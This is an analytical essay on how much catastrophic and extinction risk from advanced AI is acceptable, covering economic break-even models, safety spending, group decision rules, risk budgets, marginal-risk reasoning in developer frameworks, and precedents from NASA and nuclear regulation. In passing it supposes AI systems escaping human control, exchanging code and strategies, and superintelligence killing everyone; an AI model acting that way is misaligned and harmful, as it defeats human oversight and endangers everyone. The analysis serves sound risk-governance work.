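The curvature γ measures how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is above 1, well-being can't rise above a fixed limit, however much income grows.

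The row for γ = 2 is easy to check by hand. Jones sets the value of a year of life at six times a year's consumption, based on American safety policy. If today's consumption is 1 and death is worth 0, the yearly well-being from consuming *c* is 7 − 1/*c*. A year of life is worth 6 at today's consumption and 7 with infinite wealth, so success adds at most 1 and extinction takes away 6. The break-even formula gives 1/7, or about 14%. Jones's figure is half that, 7.1%, because, once later years are discounted, ordinary growth would deliver half the gain without AI.

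Longer lives raise the limit so much because that ceiling doesn't apply to them. If future years count as much as present ones, doubling everyone's lifespan from 100 to 200 years justifies up to a 50% risk of extinction, since a 50% chance of living 200 years averages 100 years. Jones says that a large economic literature focuses on γ above 1. For a reader who accepts that range, γ matters less than whether AI will really extend lives.

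Small changes in the risk estimate can matter just as much. In a simpler model in the same paper, AI brings 10% growth and a fixed risk of extinction each year that society runs it. If the risk is 1% a year and γ is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. But if the risk is 2% a year, it should never start, for either value of γ. A 2% chance of losing something worth six times consumption is an expected loss of 12% of consumption, which is more than the 10% that growth adds. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

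Even the strictest limit in the table, 1.9%, is very lax by industrial standards. Someone exposed to Britain's maximum risk for a member of the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, would take about 190 years to accumulate that much risk. The table also leaves out the option of waiting. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until nobody can reduce the risk further, and only then apply these limits. Houlden (2024) added pausing to the model in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, and later found that a coding error had hidden some cases in which a pause was best.

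### How much to spend on reducing the risk

A society can also spend money to reduce risk. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American output per person.

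In Jones's baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction over the next ten years, and safety work could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output on safety work every year for a decade, even if nobody cares about future generations. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was very low or spending did too little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1% of its output, or more than $310 billion, a year.

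The paper's baseline assumptions also imply a threshold of about 1 in 400, below which spending anything to reduce the chance of extinction costs more than it is worth. Few people would be comfortable ignoring a 1 in 500 chance of extinction. The threshold also depends on assuming that even the first safety measures are expensive. If a few cheap tests could remove a tenth of the risk, they would be worth buying at far lower probabilities. The paper is therefore much stronger evidence that governments spend too little on reducing the risk than that any particular level of risk is acceptable.

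### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches much higher limits by considering only people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that AI far beyond human ability could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, which would extend their remaining lives to about 1,400 years. Success then adds 1,360 years and failure takes away 40, so the break-even probability of failure is 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the break-even probability would be 33%.

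Bostrom then allows for waiting. These are some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, before adjustments for quality of life or impatience:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

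The "8 months" comes from the same comparison as the delay formula. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year reduces it by about 2 percentage points. But in the model 2.5% of people die of other causes during that year. An immediate launch would have had a 20% chance of killing them anyway, so the expected loss from waiting is also about 2% of people. Because the gain and loss are nearly equal, only a short delay is worthwhile, and the launch goes ahead with a 19% chance of killing everyone.

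This calculation overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The model uses 2.5% because it assigns everyone the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, although most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die soon. With the actual death rate, and the risk still falling by a tenth each year, immediate launch would stop being the best choice at a risk of about 6%, compared with about 19% in the model.

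Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once researchers can study a finished system, so he favors moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or perhaps a few years. He also warns that a badly run pause could drive development into secret programs or become permanent. The analysis focuses on existing people, but Bostrom does not endorse that focus as the whole of ethics, and he says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

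Many readers still objected. Häggström's *Full speed ahead* calls the position argued for in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent". In the forum discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader pointed out that living people also care about their children and about whether humanity survives. Bostrom answered that concern for parents favors a shorter wait, and that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on future generations. They do, but neglecting future generations doesn't mean a government is willing to let humanity end. Another reader asked why the main analysis left out other routes to longer life. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. This is a serious concession, because nearly all of the 97% depends on AI providing those extra centuries of life.

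Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival can also accept some AI risk, because the risk from other dangers adds up while AI is delayed. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

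All of these calculations need a figure for the loss, *L*. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. For example, officials might describe an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down a regional power grid for a week and ask each insurer what it would owe. The answers would help estimate *L* and might reveal that many insurers were exposed to the same failure.

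The exercise would not estimate how likely the attack was, but insurance prices can help with that when insurers risk their own money. If an insurer charges $20 million a year for $1 billion of cover, it presumably puts the chance of paying the full amount at no more than about 2% a year. Gabriel Weil, writing in the same magazine, wants to make AI developers buy liability insurance so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments of the danger.

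But insurers may not want the business. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policies to build up the American market for AI insurance. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover such an incident. An insurer can't lose more than its capital, so insurance could help set limits on the probability of large cyberattacks but not of extinction.

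### Deciding without agreed numbers

People who can't agree on *B*, *L* or *p* can still compare options using multi-criteria analysis. They list the criteria that matter, score each option on each criterion from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best, and give each criterion a weight.

In an invented example, a company can release a model to everyone, restrict it to vetted customers, or delay it for a year. With a full release, the chance of catastrophe is 0.11%, and over the year the public would gain $10 billion and the company would earn $5 billion. With a restricted release, the chance is 0.04%, the public would gain $6 billion and the company would earn $2 billion. With a delay, the chance is 0.01% and neither would gain anything over the year.

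| | Release | Restrict | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 0 | 70 | 100 |
| Public benefit score | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Revenue score | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Total with weights of 30%, 40% and 30% | 70 | 57 | 30 |
| Total with weights of 50%, 40% and 10% | 50 | 63 | 50 |
| Total with weights of 80%, 15% and 5% | 20 | 67 | 80 |

Each set of weights leads to a different option, even though the facts are the same. By choosing weights, a board also puts a price on the catastrophe, even if it refuses to put a price on mass death. In the second set, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points has a weight of 50% and $10 billion of public benefit has a weight of 40%. The cut is therefore worth $12.5 billion, and the catastrophe counts as a loss of $12.5 trillion. The loss is $7.5 trillion under the first set and about $53 trillion under the third.

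A company could choose weights that favor the option it already wants. The standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe guards against this by having organizations set their criteria before they analyze the risk. A company can also exclude any option above a maximum risk before it weighs the others, so that high revenue can't make up for danger. A limit of 0.05% excludes the full release, and the first set of weights then favors restriction.

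Structured decision making brings the people affected into this process. They agree on their objectives, experts estimate how each option would perform, and the group discusses the trade-offs and looks for better options. The Canadian utility BC Hydro used this approach to plan water releases from its dams with residents, First Nations and government agencies. In the AI example, participants might learn that most of the public benefit comes from a few hundred research hospitals. Releasing the model only to those hospitals might keep most of the benefit at much less risk. Changing the weights on the objectives would not have produced this option.

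Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making to deal with uncertainty about the facts. Analysts run each plan through thousands of possible futures without first deciding how likely each one is. They look for the conditions under which a plan fails, then change the plan or choose one that does tolerably well in most futures. Suppose that a full release gains $10 billion if the safeguards work and loses $50 billion if they fail, a restricted release gains $6 billion or loses $5 billion, and a delay gains and loses nothing. The restricted release is not the best choice in either case, but it is at most $5 billion worse than the best, while the delay can be $10 billion worse and the full release $50 billion worse.

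Robust plans often start small and expand only if early results are good. This suits a model that the company can withdraw, but not one that anyone can download or that might escape control. Someone also has to decide which futures to test the plans against. If, in one of them, any release kills everyone, the only plan that passes every test is never to release, and the analysts again have to argue about how likely that future is.

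### Can anyone put a value on extinction?

Human extinction is hard to value because it would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations from existing. If future people count fully, the loss is so large that almost no risk is acceptable. In Jones's model with infinite wealth but no increase in lifespan, the limit falls toward zero as the planner stops discounting the future. If people also live longer, the limit rises instead. When γ is 2, placing much more weight on the future raises it from 30% to 91%, partly because lower death rates make the population grow faster. Policy shouldn't rest on this method alone, since it can use concern for future generations to justify a 91% chance of extinction.

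Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, suggest a way around the problem. They argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on the full value of future generations, because this would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They also think governments don't need to, because an ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. This approach works well for spending decisions, but a probability limit that leaves out future generations will be too lax for anyone who thinks they matter.

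In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman raised a more technical problem in his work on climate change. Suppose a loss of 10 has a probability of 1 in 10, a loss of 100 has a probability of 1 in 100, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the average loss, so the average is infinite. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" shows that something similar can happen when probabilities fall too slowly as outcomes get worse and nothing limits how bad the outcomes can be. The break-even probability is then zero, however large the benefits are.

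One reply is that losses have a limit. Jones gives death a value of zero, so the most anyone can lose is the rest of their life. But extinction may not be the worst outcome. One of Bostrom's critics in the forum discussion worried about AI that leaves large numbers of people in permanent servitude, which a model that treats death as the worst outcome omits. William Nordhaus, another economist, objected that the theorem holds only under special assumptions. A better reply is that refusing to build AI also carries some chance of an unlimited disaster, such as an engineered pandemic that AI might have prevented. If both choices have an infinite average loss, comparing the averages doesn't show which is better, and it makes more sense to choose the one with the lower probability of disaster.

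### Rights that benefits cannot outweigh

Some people reject the calculation entirely because they think nobody may gamble with strangers' lives, however large the average gain. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. But a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and a launch would put eight billion people at risk, many of whom would refuse. Bostrom's analysis implies that people would disagree about when to launch, since the old and sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy.

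Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply, correctly, that an absolute right not to be put at risk would forbid driving and most industry. But a right can also set a maximum level of risk. Britain's regulator already treats its limit for chemical plants this way, and weighs costs against benefits only below it. Under the same rule, an AI developer could not justify a 29% chance of extinction with the prospect of longer lives. Below the maximum, it would still have to consider whether a delay or another safeguard was worthwhile, and might have to keep the risk far lower as a result.

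## How can many people's tolerances be combined into one limit?

Even people who agree that everyone has a right not to be exposed to more than some maximum risk will usually disagree about what the maximum should be. Economists have an exact rule for combining the tolerances of business partners who risk only money, but no rule works as well for a catastrophe. A group that sets a limit therefore has to decide whose view prevails when its members disagree.

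### Partners who share a loss

The rule for partners comes from Robert Wilson's 1968 theory of syndicates, groups that make a risky decision together and divide the result. Suppose each partner has the exponential utility curve that Howard used for companies, with a risk tolerance of *R*ᵢ dollars. If the partners divide every gain and loss in proportion to their tolerances, the group should behave like one person whose tolerance is the sum, *R* = Σ*R*ᵢ. A partner's share of an outcome *x* is *xR*ᵢ/*R*, and her utility depends on that share divided by *R*ᵢ, which equals *x*/*R* for every partner. All the partners therefore rank projects as a single person with tolerance *R* would.

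In an invented example, three partners have risk tolerances of $1 million, $2 million and $3 million. They consider a venture that has an even chance of gaining $4 million or losing $2 million. Each would refuse it alone, and even the most risk-tolerant partner would pay about $300,000 to avoid it. If they take shares of one-sixth, one-third and one-half, respectively, the venture is worth about $280,000 to the group, and every partner is better off.

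Smith uses similar reasoning to argue that large companies should take more financial risk than Howard's interviews suggest. A shareholder with a tolerance of $100,000 who has invested $10,000 in a $10 billion company owns a millionth of it. She would want the company to act as if its tolerance were $100 billion, ten times its value, whereas the tolerances Howard found were typically about a sixth of a company's equity. One explanation Smith considers is that Howard's figures reflect the interests of managers, whose savings and careers may depend on a single company.

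According to *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1989), this theory assumes that the members care only about money, that they can divide the payoff, and that the group takes a risk only if every member consents. None of these assumptions holds for a catastrophe. If 1,000 people would each accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, adding their tolerances gives 10%, but each person would then face the whole 10%. When nobody can take a smaller share of the harm, the highest risk that everyone accepts is the lowest individual tolerance.

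Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, raised a similar objection to the idea that governments can ignore the risk of public projects because they spread it over many taxpayers. They point out that this argument fails for public goods because each person's benefit doesn't shrink as the population grows. A pandemic is similar, since exposing billions of other people doesn't lower one person's chance of dying.

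Catastrophes also undermine Smith's case for bolder companies, which assumes that a company's gambles are independent of its shareholders' other risks. An investor who owns shares in 100 companies loses little if one goes bankrupt, but a severe AI disaster could damage all 100 and kill the investor too.

### When averaging overrules everyone

Combining tolerances is harder when people also disagree about the facts. Suppose two directors are considering a project with a benefit of 1 unit. The first puts the chance of disaster at 10% and counts a disaster as a loss of 5 units. The second puts the chance at 0.1% and the loss at 500 units. Each expects a loss of 0.5 units, so both approve.

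If the board averages the directors' estimates of probability and loss separately, it gets a probability of 5.05% and a loss of 252.5. The expected loss is then about 12.8, so the board rejects a project that both directors support.

No other way of averaging solves the problem in general. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) considers groups that form their probabilities only from members' probabilities and their values only from members' values. It also requires that the group adopt any probability all members share, and that it never choose one option when everyone prefers another. The paper proves that the only procedure that always meets these conditions takes one member's probabilities and ignores everyone else's. Philippe Mongin proved a related impossibility result in 1995 for groups that follow the standard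 axioms of rational choice.

A board can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. It could stop computing group figures and vote on the project, which both directors would approve. But then it would have no probability to publish or compare with a limit. The directors might also agree only because each is wrong about something different. If the first is right about the probability and the second about how bad a disaster would be, the expected loss is 50 and both should have refused.

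That possibility makes it more reasonable to keep the separate averages and sometimes overrule a unanimous board. The board could promise to respect unanimity only when the directors also agree about the probabilities. But it would then sometimes have to cancel a project that no director opposes.

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that a group can maximize expected utility and update its beliefs consistently if it averages values arithmetically and probabilities geometrically. With equal weights, the two directors' combined probability is about 1% and their combined expected loss is about 2.6, so the board still rejects the project.

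More dangerously, the same rule can also approve something that everyone opposes. Suppose two directors agree that a biological disaster and a cyber disaster would each be a loss of 20. One gives the biological disaster a 10% chance and the cyber disaster 0.1%, and the other does the reverse. Each expects a loss of about 2, which is more than the benefit of 1, so both oppose going ahead. But the geometric average of their estimates is about 1% for each disaster. That makes the total expected loss about 0.4, which is less than the benefit, so the board goes ahead.

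The remaining option is for all the directors to accept one source of probabilities, such as an expert panel that pools its members' estimates by a published rule. If the panel puts the chance of disaster at 1%, the first director expects a loss of 0.05 and approves, while the second expects a loss of 5 and refuses. They now know their disagreement is about values, which a vote can settle. This is probably the best option for catastrophic risks, although directors must stop acting on their own beliefs about the facts. They would need a way to challenge a panel they thought was complacent.

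### Voting rules and vetoes

Once the directors agree on a risk estimate, the voting rule determines whose tolerance becomes the limit. In an invented example, seven directors would accept yearly risks of up to 1 in 100, 1 in 300, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 3,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The last three columns show how often a board of seven would approve a project if each director independently had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of voting for it.

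| Whose approval is needed | Resulting limit | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one director | 1 in 100 | 79% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Four of seven | 1 in 3,000 | 3% | 50% | 97% |
| Five of seven | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 23% | 85% |
| All seven | 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.8% | 21% |
| An outside regulator | The regulator's own | 20% | 50% | 80% |

Real directors influence each other and read the same reports, so the rules would differ less in practice.

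Requiring four of seven votes makes the median tolerance the limit. Directors gain little by exaggerating. The most cautious one could claim to accept only a 1 in a trillion risk without moving the median. If the board used the arithmetic mean instead, the boldest director could loosen the limit from about 1 in 470 to 1 in 67 by claiming to accept a 1 in 10 risk. But whoever appoints the board can shift the median. Adding two directors who would accept a 1 in 50 risk would move it from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 1,000.

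Under a supermajority rule, the limit can depend on what happens if the vote fails. If a release needs five directors' votes, the limit is 1 in 10,000, but if it goes ahead unless five directors object, the limit is 1 in 1,000. An executive who writes the motion could therefore loosen the limit tenfold without changing any director's mind.

A veto protects the most cautious director from being outvoted, but it also lets her hold up a project until she gets something else she wants. A company that wants to go ahead needs to persuade or replace only that one director. Anthropic gives both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto by requiring each to approve a report that relies heavily on marginal risk.

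Delegating to a regulator avoids having to combine votes, but it gives companies a single office to lobby. The regulator may also depend on those companies for evidence. A company that can't change the regulator's tolerance can still run tests that make its model look safer. Delegation therefore works much better when the regulator can run its own tests.

For a board deciding about irreversible harm, refusing release unless a supermajority approves it seems a reasonable compromise. Releasing a dangerous model may do harm that can't be undone, which is worse than the months of benefits that may be lost by wrongly delaying a good one. Giving every director a veto would be more cautious, but a single mistaken or self-interested director could then block a model that would save many lives.

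### When several developers each have a limit

A company's voting rule doesn't limit the risk from other companies. If five developers each accept an independent 1% chance of catastrophe a year, the public faces a risk of 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%, a year. Over ten years, the risk is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, even though no company exceeds its limit. HSE could set its limit for one plant at a time partly because few people live near five plants, but a catastrophic AI system could harm people anywhere.

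Differences between the companies' estimates add to the danger. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who can each take an action that affects everyone. All of them want the best for the group, and their estimates of the action's value are right on average, but each estimate contains a random error. The person with the most optimistic estimate therefore decides for everyone. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, who released them in 1859 expecting little harm. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

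The effect grows quickly with the number of people. Suppose that releasing a certain kind of model has a true value of −1, meaning it would do more harm than good, and that companies' estimates of this value have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. One company would wrongly judge the release worthwhile about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one company does so is about 50% with four companies and 58% with five. Companies that all adopted the same risk tolerance would still have this problem, because the one with the lowest risk estimate would release first.

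Companies that rely on the same evidence tend to make the same errors, which weakens the effect. But the people in the model care only about the common good, while a real company also expects to make money from a release.

Sharing evidence may help, but people often still disagree afterwards. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that each person ask what they would believe if they knew their estimate was the most optimistic. In one version of their model, a person deciding alone should act whenever the estimated value is above zero, but each of two people should act only if it is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. An AI company could likewise demand stronger evidence of safety when more competitors can release a similar model.

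Giving everyone a veto would create the opposite problem. If the release had a true value of +1, at least one of the five companies would wrongly block it 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this arrangement to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

### Dividing a shared risk budget

A public authority could instead set a limit on the total risk and divide it among the developers. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a similar "risk budget" for a single AI system, which limits the risk each component may contribute. If an authority divided a total limit of 1 in 10,000 a year equally among five developers, each would be allowed about 1 in 50,000. If a sixth company entered, the authority would have to cut each share to about 1 in 60,000 or keep the new company out.

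Equal shares of the allowed risk would let a company with a thousand customers create as much risk as one with a billion. Shares based on the number of users would favor companies that are already large. An authority could auction the shares, as some governments do with pollution permits, but the highest bidder would be the company that could earn the most from taking risks, which may not be the one that does the most good. Any division would also be hard to enforce, because nobody can yet measure the risk accurately enough to catch a small overrun.

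The total risk might also differ from the sum of the companies' shares. If the companies' models share a flaw, the total could be lower, which is a harmless error. But Williams and colleagues warn that risks can compound. An attacker might combine two models with different strengths to do more harm than either would allow alone, and several models that escaped human control might exchange code and strategies. An authority would therefore need to leave part of the budget unassigned to cover such interactions.

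### Marginal risk and rising baselines

Many developers consider how much risk they add to what others have already created, rather than dividing a total. Williams and colleagues found that, in October 2025, at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks explicitly or implicitly compared the company's risk with the risk from competitors' models.

Alaga and Chen warn in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* that each model can look safe by this standard while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose each company may release a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one available. If five companies take turns releasing models, each releases two a year, and they always use the whole allowance, the riskiest model will be 2.6 times as risky after one year and 17 times after three. Raman and colleagues warn of this kind of exponential growth when developers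 use existing models as the baseline.

A company can also pass the test by taking smaller steps. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* points out that a developer whose next model would add too much risk could release several intermediate models, each adding an acceptable amount, and reach the same point just as quickly. A limit on how much risk a company may add per year would prevent this, but the post's author had not seen anyone propose one.

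Alaga and Chen recommend that companies specify whether their baseline includes existing AI models and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A fixed baseline, such as the technology available in 2023, would at least let companies see the total risk grow.

The developers reply that restraint by one company may not make anyone safer. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 policy that its safeguards might reduce the risk less if a competitor lacked comparable ones. It reserved the right to weaken its safeguards in that case if doing so did "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and promised to confirm the situation rigorously, announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind wrote that some precautions have much less value unless the whole industry adopts them.

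This reply is strongest for misuse of models that anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Blocking a terrorist from getting help from one model achieves little if another model will give the same help in five minutes.

But the terrorist has to know about the other model and be able to switch to it easily. Williams and colleagues question whether attackers can always switch, since they may not know which model is the most dangerous or may find it hard to run. A company that wants to weaken its safeguards must also know what a competitor's model can do and how well that model's protections work, but companies struggle to assess even their own models. The number of people hurt by accidents, such as harmful medical advice, will probably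 rise with the number of users, whatever competitors do.

For loss of control, how much one company adds to the total risk depends on how dangerous the others are. If five developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, removing one reduces the yearly risk from 4.9% to 3.9%, or by almost the full percentage point. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* describes a much worse case, in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligent system and the first such system has a 90% chance of killing everyone. Removing one developer then reduces the risk of extinction only from 89% to 86%.

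Using marginal risk as a limit is flawed because, as the two cases show, it allows a company to do more when its competitors are more reckless, since its own contribution then looks smaller. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies also count the risk they expect from competitors' future models, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Some courts have rejected a similar excuse. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would cause cancer. Each mine's owner could truthfully say that protecting the worker there would have made no difference. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise none would be responsible for a harm they caused together.

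The developers are still right that stopping alone can be costly and achieve little. A passage quoted in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* raises the concern that responsible companies might keep their commitments while others ignore them. If each company promised to stop on the condition that the others did too, that would partly solve this problem. If each would rather join the others in stopping than take a large risk, they mainly need a way to verify that everyone has stopped. If each would rather continue while the others stop, they also need someone to enforce the agreement.

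In the meantime, a company can publish the total risk alongside its own contribution. GovAI notes that Anthropic's Risk Reports assess both, so Anthropic can say that it considers the industry's risk unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. This warns governments but leaves the public exposed to the risk.

### People who never agreed to the risk

Every voting rule for boards leaves out most of the people at risk. Smith explains that managers have a legal duty to act in shareholders' interests, while contracts and other laws protect employees and lenders. Someone on another continent who might die in an AI-assisted pandemic has no contract with the company and no vote at its meetings.

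Wilson's partners don't have this problem, because each of them agrees to join the syndicate. Requiring the consent of everyone exposed to AI would give the most cautious person on Earth a veto, and at least one person would surely refuse to accept any risk.

Letting a majority decide is more practical but could be unfair to the minority. In the Australian survey, half the respondents refused a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for longer lives and a solution to climate change, so the median tolerance for that trade was roughly 1%. If that became the limit, the more willing half would impose the risk on the rest. Even spread over ten years, a 1% chance of death would be ten times the maximum annual risk that Britain allows an industrial plant to pose to a member of the public.

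A fairer approach would protect the minority by setting a maximum risk for each person, as Britain does. Elected representatives would then decide how much risk below that maximum the benefits justify. Companies could choose a stricter limit but not a looser one. Children and future generations would still have no vote, so the maximum would have to protect them as well.

People in other countries would have no vote either, but a government doesn't need a treaty to take their deaths into account. An American regulator could refuse to approve a model that exposed people in Kenya to more danger than the regulator would allow for Americans.

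## Have stated limits constrained decisions in other industries?

A risk limit, however fairly chosen, protects people only if someone acts differently because of it. Compliance doesn't prove that anyone did, since an organization may comply with a limit it would never have exceeded, or with one it loosened last month. Four tests give a better idea of whether a limit had any effect:

1. Did anyone fix the limit before knowing the estimate?
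2. Did the limit change a decision?
3. When the limit got in the way, did the organization change the limit or the estimate instead of its plans?
4. Could an outsider enforce it?

The third test needs care, because a new estimate may be better than the old one. A new estimate is more suspicious if the people who want to go ahead produce it just as they reach the limit.

| Limit | Fixed first? | Changed a decision? | Limit or estimate adjusted? | Outside enforcement? |
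|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's limit for commercial spacecraft | Yes | Probably | NASA took on part of the requirement itself | NASA could reject a spacecraft, but outsiders could only advise NASA |
| US nuclear safety goals, applied to filters | Yes | Yes, against adding safety equipment | The estimate fell, with little effect on the outcome | The regulator could give plant owners orders |
| Dutch limit for earthquakes at Groningen | No | Partly | Unclear | Residents could go to court |
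| JPMorgan's trading limits | Yes | Yes, for a few weeks | Both | The regulator had the reports but did not act |

### Spaceflight

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers gave the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that a 1 in 100,000 chance would mean NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

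Challenger broke apart on the 25th shuttle flight. The engineers' figure implied about a 22% chance of losing at least one shuttle within 25 flights, while the managers' figure implied a 1 in 4,000 chance. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in every 68 flights.

A numerical limit would not have helped much unless NASA had also decided whose estimate of the risk to compare with it. If the limit had been 1 in 270, the managers' estimate would have been lower than the limit by a factor of 370, while the engineers' estimate would have exceeded it. Feynman also found that the criteria NASA used to certify shuttles for flight often developed "a gradually decreasing strictness". This kind of change is hard for outsiders to notice because nobody has to announce it.

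NASA did adopt a limit for the spacecraft that replaced the shuttle. Its contracts with Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station allowed at most a 1 in 270 chance that an accident would kill or permanently disable a crew member during a 210-day mission. *NASA Expects Commercial Crew Providers to Achieve Safety Requirements* reports that NASA set the limit at the beginning of the program, so it passes the first test. The limit was also ambitious, since the equivalent figure for the shuttle at the end of its program was 1 in 90, according to *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold*.

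The two companies struggled for years to meet the requirement. NASASpaceflight's *NASA evaluating CCP Loss Of Crew and Mishap procedures* (2015) describes how NASA assigned part of the requirement to the contractors and the rest to its own program, which would meet its share through how it operated the spacecraft. The overall limit stayed at 1 in 270, but the companies no longer had to achieve all of it through design. The program's options included spending less time in orbit and having astronauts inspect the spacecraft during a spacewalk, though NASA's safety panel warned that the spacewalk carried its own risk.

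An organization can meet a risk limit for each mission without making the whole activity safer. Aviation Week's *NASA Aiming for Safer Space Taxis With Analytical Risk Assessment* reports a separate limit of 1 in 500 for launch and re-entry, which leaves about 1 in 590 of the overall 1 in 270 for the 210 days in orbit. If the risk in orbit builds up evenly, halving the stay would improve the overall figure for a mission to about 1 in 350. But NASA would then need twice as many launches to keep the station staffed, so the total risk over 420 days would rise from about 0.7% to 1.1%.

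Both spacecraft eventually passed. GAO, Congress's auditor, had recommended that NASA decide before certification how it would determine its own tolerance for the risk of losing a crew. NASA determined that tolerance for Boeing's spacecraft in August 2019 and for SpaceX's in March 2020, and recorded that each company had met its contract. SpaceX flew its first astronauts two months later. NASA had fixed the contractual limit long before it knew the estimates, but it settled its own tolerance when rejecting either spacecraft would have been very expensive.

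Four months after NASA recorded that Boeing had met the requirement, a software error kept Boeing's capsule from reaching the station on an uncrewed test flight. Analysts can only count the kinds of failure they think to include, though this failure doesn't prove that the calculated risk was wrong. Doug Hurley, who commanded SpaceX's first crewed flight, told SpaceNews that the numbers were a factor in assessing the risk but "certainly not exclusive".

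This is still the most encouraging of the four cases. The companies kept working on a problem they might otherwise have left alone, probably because NASA could refuse to fly its astronauts with them. NASA itself was under much weaker pressure. Its safety panel could warn it and GAO could make recommendations, but neither could stop a launch.

### Filters for American reactors

During the Fukushima accident in 2011, operators struggled to release pressure from the reactors' containment structures. Venting can keep a containment from bursting, but after the core has melted it also releases radioactive material, most of which a filter would catch. The United States had 31 reactors with similar containments, and the NRC had to decide whether their owners should install filters.

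Under American rules, the NRC can normally impose new equipment on an existing plant only if it would substantially increase safety and justify its cost. There is an exception for equipment that a plant needs for adequate protection, but the staff did not rely on it. In 2012 the staff of the NRC made these estimates for each plant:

| | Vents that work after a core melts | The same vents with a filter |
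|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2.0 million | $16.1 million |
| Benefit if such accidents happen once in 50,000 reactor-years | $0.9 million | $1.6 million |
| Benefit if they happen once in 5,000 reactor-years | $9.4 million | $16.5 million |

The staff considered the lower frequency representative. At that frequency, a filter would cost about ten times what it was worth, while at the higher frequency it would just pay for itself. The 31 reactors had an average of 25 years left on their licenses, so the chance of at least one such accident among them in that time was about 1.5% at the lower frequency and about 14% at the higher one. No accident record was long enough to determine with confidence which was right.

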